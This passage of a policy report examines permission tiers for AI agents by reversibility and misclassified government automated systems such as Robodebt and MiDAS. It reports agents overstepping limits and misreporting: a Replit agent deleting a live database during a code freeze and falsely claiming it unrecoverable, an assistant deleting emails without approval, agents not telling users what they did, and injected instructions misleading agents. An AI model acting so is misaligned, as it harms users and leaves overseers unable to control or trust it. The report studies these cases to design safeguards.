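Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it operates with a given model, set of tools and environment. Adding a tool that can change a database would require a new certificate. Certificates would help buyers predict an agent's behaviour, but a single level would still cover all the agent's actions. Level 4 comes closest to a rule for each action, because the user can list in advance which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues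 leave open how an agent could reliably tell which other actions are consequential.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May. Under the framework, autonomy makes errors more likely and reversibility limits their impact. In IMDA's example, an agent can easily move a meeting it booked at the wrong time but can't take back an email sent to outsiders. The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making payments, and for unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. It is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

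The framework includes a detailed example from Dayos, a business software company that uses an agent to handle its staff's IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the person asking confirms, with biweekly audits of a sample |
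| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

This is a good model because it sorts the work rather than the agent, but Dayos seems wrong to count access requests as fully reversible. If the agent mistakenly lets a new employee into the salary folder, an engineer can withdraw the access, but the employee will still know any salaries they saw. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access in R3, where a person must approve each one. Dayos could split the category, letting the agent grant access to a printer but not to personal data.

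### Making actions easier to undo

A company can also redesign an action so that it is safe to allow with less checking.

| Method | How it works | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent writes a message and a person sends it | Errors the person overlooks |
| Delayed sending | The message waits for ten minutes, during which anyone can cancel it | Errors that people notice later |
| Backup | The system saves a copy before each change | Anything outsiders have already seen |
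| Spending limit | The payment system refuses larger amounts | Many small payments, unless there is also a daily limit |
| Trial run | The agent lists its changes or makes them on a copy | Differences between the copy and the real system |

Backups are the most useful of these for files and databases. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves the current state before the agent deletes or overwrites anything. The copy has to exist before the action starts, so the action should wait for approval if the save fails.

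Restoring a backup can erase changes made after it was saved. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then added a colleague's later edit to a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the two sets of changes removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, this method left the file unchanged so that a person could resolve the conflict.

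Someone also has to test whether an undo command works. In the same study, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text from a rich-text box was lost in all three. A rule that classed "close tab" as reversible would therefore be wrong for some users.

Some actions can't be undone exactly but can be remedied, such as by cancelling a flight for a fee. *POLAR* (2026) scores a tool call by searching for later steps that would reverse or compensate for it. An exact reversal keeps its full weight, while a remedy loses weight in proportion to the loss. If both weights are on a scale from 0 to 1, a remedy with a full starting weight and a loss weight of 0.2 scores 0.8. An action with an outside effect that nobody can take back scores zero. A cancelled train ticket and a cancelled factory order could both score 0.8, so the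 company still needs a spending limit.

Trial runs can be simple. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) had agents predict the effect of each change, list specific ways it could be wrong, and test those with harmless checks before acting. An agent about to delete last year's guest list might check whether this year's invitations still take addresses from it. They found that the method beat stronger alternatives, and argued that a wrong action often passes when an agent checks only for reasons it is right.

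None of these methods can retrieve disclosed data or a message that someone has read. A company can cancel a leaked password, but it can't recover what a stranger copied before the password was cancelled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reported incidents and exploits in which agents harmed files or leaked secrets. Among cases where it was clear whether the data could be recovered, 40% were unrecoverable, including 23% with total loss. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary mistake is permanent.

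Restarting the agent doesn't undo its actions either. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's stored information, which a developer can always restore to an earlier point, from its effects on the outside world. If the developer restores the party agent to the moment before it paid the deposit, the restaurant still has the money, and the agent may pay again. The record of completed payments should therefore be stored where a restart doesn't erase it.

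### Harmless steps that do harm together

Suppose a theatre asks an agent to put photographs of its opening night online for journalists. The agent takes four steps.

| Step | Effect if done alone | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Create an empty folder called "Press" | None that matters | Delete it |
| Let anyone on the web open the folder | People can see an empty folder | Restrict it again |
| Link to the folder from the theatre's website | Visitors find an empty folder | Remove the link |
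| Move the opening-night files into the folder | The files are in a new place | Move them back |

The opening-night files include the photographs and a guest list with home addresses. After the last step, anyone can download the addresses. The theatre can reverse all four steps in a minute and restore every file and setting exactly, but it can't delete the copies strangers have made.

A rule based only on the type of action would allow every step. Putting "move files" in a stricter class wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent could move the files first and then change the folder's setting to open, which would publish the addresses. The check has to depend on the current state of the system. For each action, it should determine who could see the files afterwards and require approval if that includes anyone outside the theatre.

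Waghmare and Sufi tested a cruder rule, under which an agent that has read any data needs approval for every later action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including some in which hidden instructions had misled the agent. The rule would have stopped the harmful action for approval in all 29 cases where they could identify one. A rule that required approval for changes but not for reading would have caught 18. The stricter rule added only nine approval prompts across 1,209 ordinary tasks. All of the improvement came from counting web page visits as a possible way to send data out, so the result may not carry over to other agents.

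### How often agents take irreversible actions

The best measurement comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through its models. It used its own model, Claude, to assess the risk of each call, the agent's autonomy, and whether a person was involved. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

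The 0.8% is far below the 21% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi put in their strictest class, but the two figures are compatible because an agent may read files often and hardly ever use its tool for deleting databases.

If the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible were spread evenly, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, which means many long tasks will have none and some will have dozens.

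Anthropic described several limits of the study. It covered one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. Claude couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests, and it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. The study also judged each call in isolation, so it could have classified the theatre's four steps as four reversible actions.

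### Whether models hold back

Permission rules would matter less if agents reliably stopped before a serious mistake. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. A model had to get both right to score, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero.

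The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. The models were no more careful when a task involved changing something, holding back correctly in 58.5% of such tasks, compared with 61.8% of those that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and were stopped only by the simulated account's low balance, which was in effect a spending limit.

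Tests of newer models have also found gaps. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) built puzzles in which reading a record could rule out an option the agent needed later. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and two other models read the harmful record in a quarter to three-quarters of attempts. For the newer models, one reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes, and a reminder on every record prevented most. The puzzles involve time travel and are very different from office work, but the results suggest putting a warning next to the action it concerns instead of in a long list of instructions at the start.

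Agents may also fail to report what they have done. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found that agents acted more readily when they could undo the action. In one version of the test, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about it in no more than half of the cases where they acted. This is a problem for any rule that lets an agent act first and notify someone afterwards. The system that carries out the action, rather than the agent, should send the notice.

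Instructions alone may not stop an agent from doing damage. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a 2025 case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, and the customer, Jason Lemkin, later restored it, so an agent's own account of what it can undo is weak evidence.

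The same paper describes how OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. She believed the agent had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised a long conversation. IMDA recommends enforcing approvals in the surrounding software wherever possible, because a model can "forget" an instruction. If the database had blocked all deletions during the freeze, the agent could not have deleted anything from it.

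### Approval prompts and the habit of clicking

The simplest safeguard is to ask a person for permission before every action, but people soon tire of being asked. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users, so many of them were probably still watching it.

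Anthropic concluded that regulators shouldn't require human approval of every action an AI agent takes, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells AI agents and benefits if they run with fewer interruptions, but the research on human oversight supports much of its argument. The argument is weakest for irreversible actions, because a user who is watching can interrupt an agent that is rewriting the wrong file but usually can't recall an email it has already sent.

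Users can catch more mistakes when an agent asks for permission less often. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, of which four are irreversible, in line with Anthropic's figure of 0.8%. If the user has to approve all 500 and reads 5% of the prompts properly, they properly check an average of one irreversible action every five days. If the agent asks only about the four and the user reads 75% of those prompts properly, they check three a day. Even if the sorting missed half of the irreversible actions, the user would check 1.5 a day. The actions that nobody approves then need backups and logs.

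Asking too rarely is also risky. In Waghmare and Sufi's recorded runs, a rule requiring permission only for the most severe actions would have produced 0.9 prompts per ordinary task instead of 1.6, but would have caught only 9 of the 29 harmful actions.

By default, Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's examples, reads files without asking but needs permission to edit them or run operating system commands. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. The agent explains complicated commands in plain language and asks again if a previously approved type of command looks suspicious. Permanent permission is convenient for a command that only lists files, but riskier for one that deletes whatever is in a folder, because the folder's contents may change after the user approves the command.

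Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reduces permission prompts by letting approved commands run and running others in an isolated environment. An automatic reviewer checks most of the remaining actions. When the company ran the same test case repeatedly, the reviewer sometimes allowed it six times out of ten and blocked it the other four, which usually meant that the written policy was too vague. People who set permissions by hand could test their policies by giving ten employees the same request and seeing whether they agree on allowing it.

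IMDA suggests watching for approvers who respond very quickly or hardly ever refuse. Quick responses are a fairly good warning sign, but a low refusal rate may just mean that the agent makes few mistakes. A company can check whether approvers are catching mistakes by planting a few bad requests, like the test files suggested for the benefits agency's caseworkers.

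## Where systems have been put in the wrong class

Permission classes for AI agents are too new to have much of a record, so the best evidence on misclassification comes from older government software. Misclassification means putting a system in a tier that demands clearly less or more than its errors warrant. Harm alone doesn't prove it, because a correctly classified system can still make mistakes. It can happen in three ways:

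- Someone applies a sound rule wrongly, for example by answering a questionnaire on a false assumption.
- Officials apply a rule correctly, but the rule draws the line in the wrong place.
- No tiering rule covers the system at all.

A second reader can catch a wrong answer on a questionnaire, but usually only a legislator or a central department can move the boundary between classes or widen a rule's scope.

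Of the four cases below, only ArriveCAN went through a tiering scheme. The others began before such schemes existed, so today's rules can be applied to them only in hindsight.

| Case | Tier at the time | Likely class under the EU AI Act | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArriveCAN, Canada, 2022 | Level II of IV | Faulty part probably not AI | Rule wrongly applied |
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | None | Probably not AI | No tiering rule |
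| Childcare benefits model, Netherlands, from 2013 | None, but EU law restricted decisions made solely by software | High-risk | Line in the wrong place |
| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–2015 | None | Probably not AI | No tiering rule |

### ArriveCAN

In 2022, people entering Canada had to submit their vaccination details through an app or website called ArriveCAN. Fully vaccinated travellers were exempt from a 14-day quarantine. On 28 June the government released a version of the app that wrongly recorded these travellers as not exempt if someone with an Apple device selected them for a trip, saved the form and finished it later. The app then told them to quarantine or risk a fine of up to C$5,000. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) put the number of people affected at about 10,200.

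Border officers reviewed travellers' details but could not have caught the mistake, because they used a separate program that determined exemptions independently and correctly showed these travellers as exempt. ArriveCAN's record changed only if an officer changed something on the screen, and the officers saw nothing to change.

The government had assessed ArriveCAN in October 2021 and put it at level II. It judged the effects "reversible and brief in duration" because an officer would inspect a proof of vaccination by hand if the app failed to recognise it. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2021) was about scanning these proofs, and its description of scanning errors was fair. Level II may have been right for the scanner, but it was a poor guide to the part of the app that ordered people to stay at home.

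A higher level might not have helped, because Level III requires a person to make the final decision, and officials believed ArriveCAN already met that requirement. The Privacy Commissioner recommended a stricter design, in which the system can't act against anyone until an identifiable officer has recorded a decision. Testers can check this easily by having the officer do nothing and seeing whether the system still sends the notice.

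The border agency had run more than 1,800 test cases on the new version. The fault affected 0.5% of submissions, so 1,800 random submissions would have included about nine faulty ones. The chance of including none was one in 8,000. The test cases evidently did not reflect how people used the app.

The agency identified the fault on 14 July, after travellers had complained, and fixed it on 20 July. The government emailed the people affected on 26 July. Anyone who had arrived by 12 July and obeyed the notice would already have finished the quarantine. The number who obeyed is unclear because helpline staff told callers to ignore the notices. If everyone had obeyed, they would have spent about 143,000 days in quarantine in total. The agency refused to correct its own records until 30 May 2023, the day the Commissioner's report went to Parliament.

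### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid social security. It took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and receives benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The tax record shows A$13,000 for the year. The system averages this to A$500 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates a debt of 13 × A$200, or A$2,600, although the student owes nothing.

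According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government used averaging to claim at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some had probably been overpaid, but averaging could not show which.

No tiering rule covered Robodebt. An equivalent scheme in Europe today would probably fall outside the AI Act too, because the Act applies only to AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that follows fixed rules written by people, such as software that calculates simple averages. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Act's own recitals also exclude such rules. In *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*, Bushell-Embling (2023) quoted the AI researcher Anton van den Hengel as saying that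 Robodebt used no AI and simply applied human decisions at scale.

Canada's directive covers more than AI, and it would probably cover Robodebt, because Robodebt's income averaging replaced an officer's judgement about what someone had actually earned. A department could still claim that averaging falls under the directive's exemption for plain calculations.

Individual appeals exposed the scheme's fault early but did not stop it. The government stopped averaging only after people sued, and during a class action it admitted that it had no proper legal basis for the debts. It promised to cancel them all and had refunded A$707.9 million by the time of the 2021 settlement. The settlement added A$112 million, or roughly A$260 for each of about 394,000 people after the main legal costs.

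Evidence from a later public inquiry led to a second settlement. In June 2026, a judge approved A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to include about A$1 billion in uncollected debts that the government cancelled. Refunds and settlements come to about A$1.4 billion, but they cannot help people who died by suicide after receiving a demand.

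A high tier might not have prevented any of this, since officials who overlooked social security law might also have overlooked a rule on automation. A tier would have been most useful if it had made the method public, because anyone with a casual worker's payslips could then have found the flaw in an afternoon. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and open their rules to independent experts, though it was addressing automation in general rather than AI.

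An error in a simple calculation can go uncorrected for a very long time. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) describes a separate group of unlawfully calculated Australian welfare debts, worth A$4.31 billion and affecting almost three million people. People had repaid 91% of that money before the government began recalculating the debts.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

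The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past applications, gave new ones a risk score and passed the highest-scoring ones to officials. For part of that time, the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials did not learn why the model had selected a family, and the authority could stop payments while they investigated.

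European data protection law already restricted decisions made solely by automated means. That restriction gave parents little protection here because officials made the final decisions, even though the score had determined which families came under suspicion.

The AI Act classifies this case better. Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues (2025) note in *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?* that the Dutch algorithms could learn, unlike Robodebt's averaging, so they would probably count as AI. The model would be high-risk, even though officials reviewed its results, because it profiled people and helped to evaluate their eligibility for a public benefit.

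The model caused only part of the harm. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agencies. Under the authority's reading of the benefits law, which the courts upheld until 2019, a small mistake could cost a family its entire allowance. A parent who received €10,000 and couldn't prove a €300 contribution might have to repay all of it. Better software would have sent fewer innocent families into that process but would not have made it less harsh. The number of victims the model selected is unknown.

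Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament spent years exposing the scandal. The government resigned over it in January 2021, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. About 70,000 parents have applied for compensation. The government has recognised more than 40,000 as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. Many waited years for a full settlement, and some had lost homes or jobs long before it came.

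### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records, and sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year. When the figures disagreed, it posted a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account. Many of these people had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked their accounts. Someone who did not reply within ten days could be found guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case.

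The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, plus repayment and interest. A claimant wrongly accused of taking US$3,000 could owe US$15,000 before interest, and the state could take the money from the claimant's wages and tax refunds.

Lawsuits and press reports led the state to stop making fully automated findings in 2015 and review old cases. The review's results, published in 2017, are a rare measurement of how often such a system was wrong.

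| How the agency made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | About 40,200 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | About 22,600 | 44% |

If just 15% of automated findings were right, making them was worthwhile only if a missed fraud was nearly six times as bad as a false accusation. Few people would accept that ratio. The second row shows that decisions could be unreliable even when a person was involved. It doesn't show that human involvement halved the error rate, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

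The state refunded about US$21 million and later agreed to pay another US$20 million to settle a class action. Like Robodebt, MiDAS mostly applied fixed rules, so a law limited to AI could miss it. A rule for all automated decisions would have covered the 40,200 cases in the first row. But if it applied only to "solely" automated decisions, it could have missed the other 22,600, nearly 10,000 of which were wrong.

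### Useful systems in too high a tier

A system can also be put in too strict a tier, which harms people who go without a useful service. Good evidence of this harm is scarce because people who would have benefited from an abandoned project usually never hear of it, whereas someone who receives a false debt notice can show it to a journalist. Governments also publish lists of the systems they use but seldom of those they abandoned.

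A New South Wales government system that refunds part of drivers' road tolls under fixed criteria may have been put in the wrong class. Bello y Villarino and colleagues classified 163 of the state's systems, including this one, under two schemes. The main rater rated it an elevated risk under the state's own framework because it makes decisions that affect many people, but a second rater disagreed. The raters also disagreed about three chatbots, including one that plans tourists' itineraries.

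The state's framework makes such results likely. Officials must treat a system's risk as elevated if it shows any one of six warning signs or if they are unsure. But an elevated rating only leads to a self-assessment, and the system goes to a review committee only if its risk is still high after precautions. The toll refund system was running or in development at the time of the study, so there is no sign that the framework stopped it.

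Some invented figures show when a high tier would be excessive. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 1,000 drivers an average of A$300 each, and two-thirds get the money after asking again. The remaining loss is about A$100,000. If a full assessment costs A$100,000 and would halve the errors, it would save only A$50,000 and wouldn't be worth doing. If nobody could get a refusal corrected, the assessment would save A$150,000 and be worth doing.

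Medical devices provide stronger evidence that strict classes can delay products. EU rules that took effect in 2021 moved much medical software from the class that makers can certify themselves into classes that need an outside assessment. There were too few assessors for medical devices as a whole, and in 2023 the EU gave makers several more years to comply because it feared shortages of devices. Most of the affected devices had nothing to do with AI. The delays don't prove that devices were classed too high, since an assessor shortage can hold up dangerous devices as well as safe ones.

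Companies that complain their system was put in too high a tier should have to show more than an abandoned product, which may not have worked anyway. They would need to compare the system's errors with those of the existing process and show that the extra duties wouldn't have reduced the system's errors enough to justify the delay. None of the evidence on government systems above includes such a comparison.

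Regulators can avoid some of this trouble by treating approvals and refusals separately. The toll software could automatically pay claims it finds valid and send any it would refuse to a person. Drivers with approved claims would get their money quickly, and the software could not wrongly refuse anyone. This works less well if the remaining claims wait months for review.

### How systems end up in the wrong tier

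The label "decision support" often puts a system in a lower tier than it belongs in. In the Dutch case, the official's signature mattered more in law than the score that had flagged the family. Driver-assistance labels and the AI Act's Article 6(3) exemptions can have a similar effect. Testing reviewers with planted errors, as the benefits agency could, would show whether the lower tier is justified.

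Narrow definitions of AI leave out simple programs that do serious damage. Bello y Villarino and colleagues rated New South Wales systems under the state's framework, and three-fifths of those they rated high-risk did not meet the EU's definition of AI. The researchers worked from short descriptions and could not rate every system, so the exact share is uncertain, but the conclusion would change only if three-fifths were a large overestimate.

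A narrow definition also gives suppliers a reason to choose a cruder method, as AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, warned while the AI Act was still a proposal. A supplier could replace a tested fraud model with a points table written by an official, and the new system could make more mistakes yet fall outside the high-risk class. The definition's boundary is also unclear. The Commission's guidelines mention logistic regression, a common way to estimate a probability from several facts about a person, among methods that can fall outside the definition. ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group, argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the exclusion covers logistic regression only when it is used to speed up other calculations, and that a system using it to assess people for benefits is still AI.

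Legislators chose the narrow definition to keep ordinary software out of a law written for AI. But sorting systems by the stakes of their decisions can also separate out ordinary software. Any sensible scheme would put a spreadsheet that orders printer paper in the lowest tier, however it defined AI.

Officials can also underestimate a system by imagining one mistake at a time. Robodebt's average claim was about A$4,100, and an office could cancel one such claim in minutes. But if the office can correct 100 cases a week, 10,000 wrong ones will take nearly two years, and the last families in the queue may lose their homes. A questionnaire should therefore ask how long the organisation would need to correct the same mistake in every case the system handles in a month. The answers about reversibility for ArriveCAN might have been different if that question had been included.

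Self-assessment makes all these problems worse, because the people who classify a system often want to use it soon. For example, the department responsible for Canada's insurance model scored it just inside the lowest level. Even people with nothing to gain find the task hard. When a second researcher rated 34 of the New South Wales systems, the two researchers agreed on only 18. In nine of the other 16 cases, the first gave a definite answer and the second could not tell, probably because the first knew more about the systems. Fuller descriptions would help with that, but they would do less to stop a department from picking the convenient answer whenever two are defensible. Someone outside the department should therefore reclassify a random sample of its systems.

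A system can also change until its original tier no longer fits. The border agency released 177 further versions of ArriveCAN in two and a half years, about one every five days, which is too often to repeat a full assessment each time. An organisation can instead list the changes that require a new assessment, such as letting a system act on people it previously only listed, or dropping a check, as HM Revenue & Customs did with payroll data. Such a list would not have caught ArriveCAN's fault, which came from a mistake in the "save" feature, so ordinary testing has to cover changes of that kind.

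Finally, a small difference in score can greatly change the duties that apply. On Canada's current scale, a system with 84 points out of 169 may make final decisions by itself, while one with 87 may not. Two systems that close together are probably about equally risky, and a department just above the line has an obvious incentive to change an answer or two to lower its score. That incentive would be weaker if some duties rose gradually with the score. For example, a department could check 1% of decisions at 40 points, 3% at 80 and 5% at 120.

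### The case for tiers

Tiers are still worth using despite these failures, because they take less staff time than calculating a separate threshold for every system. Suppose a full analysis of error costs, reversibility and appeals takes 20 working days. Analysing all 163 New South Wales systems would take 3,260 days. If a half-day screening put 50 of them in a high tier and only those got the full analysis, the work would take about 1,080 days, a third as long. Staff could spend the time saved on the systems most likely to hurt someone.

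Tiers are also predictable, like the AI Act's fixed classes, and they leave a department fewer figures to choose in its own favour.

The results are not arbitrary either. Bello y Villarino and colleagues could classify 104 of the systems under both the EU's risk categories and the state's. The two schemes agreed on 76, or 73%, compared with about 53% expected by chance. Much of the disagreement was about systems that one scheme's list or warning signs happened not to cover. Officials can correct such gaps over time. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that Canada has repeatedly updated its questionnaire and scoring since 2019.

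Auditors should spend some of the time saved by using tiers on looking for mistakes in the lowest tier, since nobody else is likely to examine those systems. In the example, that tier would contain 113 systems. If five of them belonged in a higher tier, a full analysis of ten chosen at random would have about a 38% chance of finding at least one of the five. Examining a different ten each year would raise that chance to about 79% after three years and take 200 days' work a year. The auditors should also investigate any system that attracts a sudden run of complaints, without waiting for it to be sampled.
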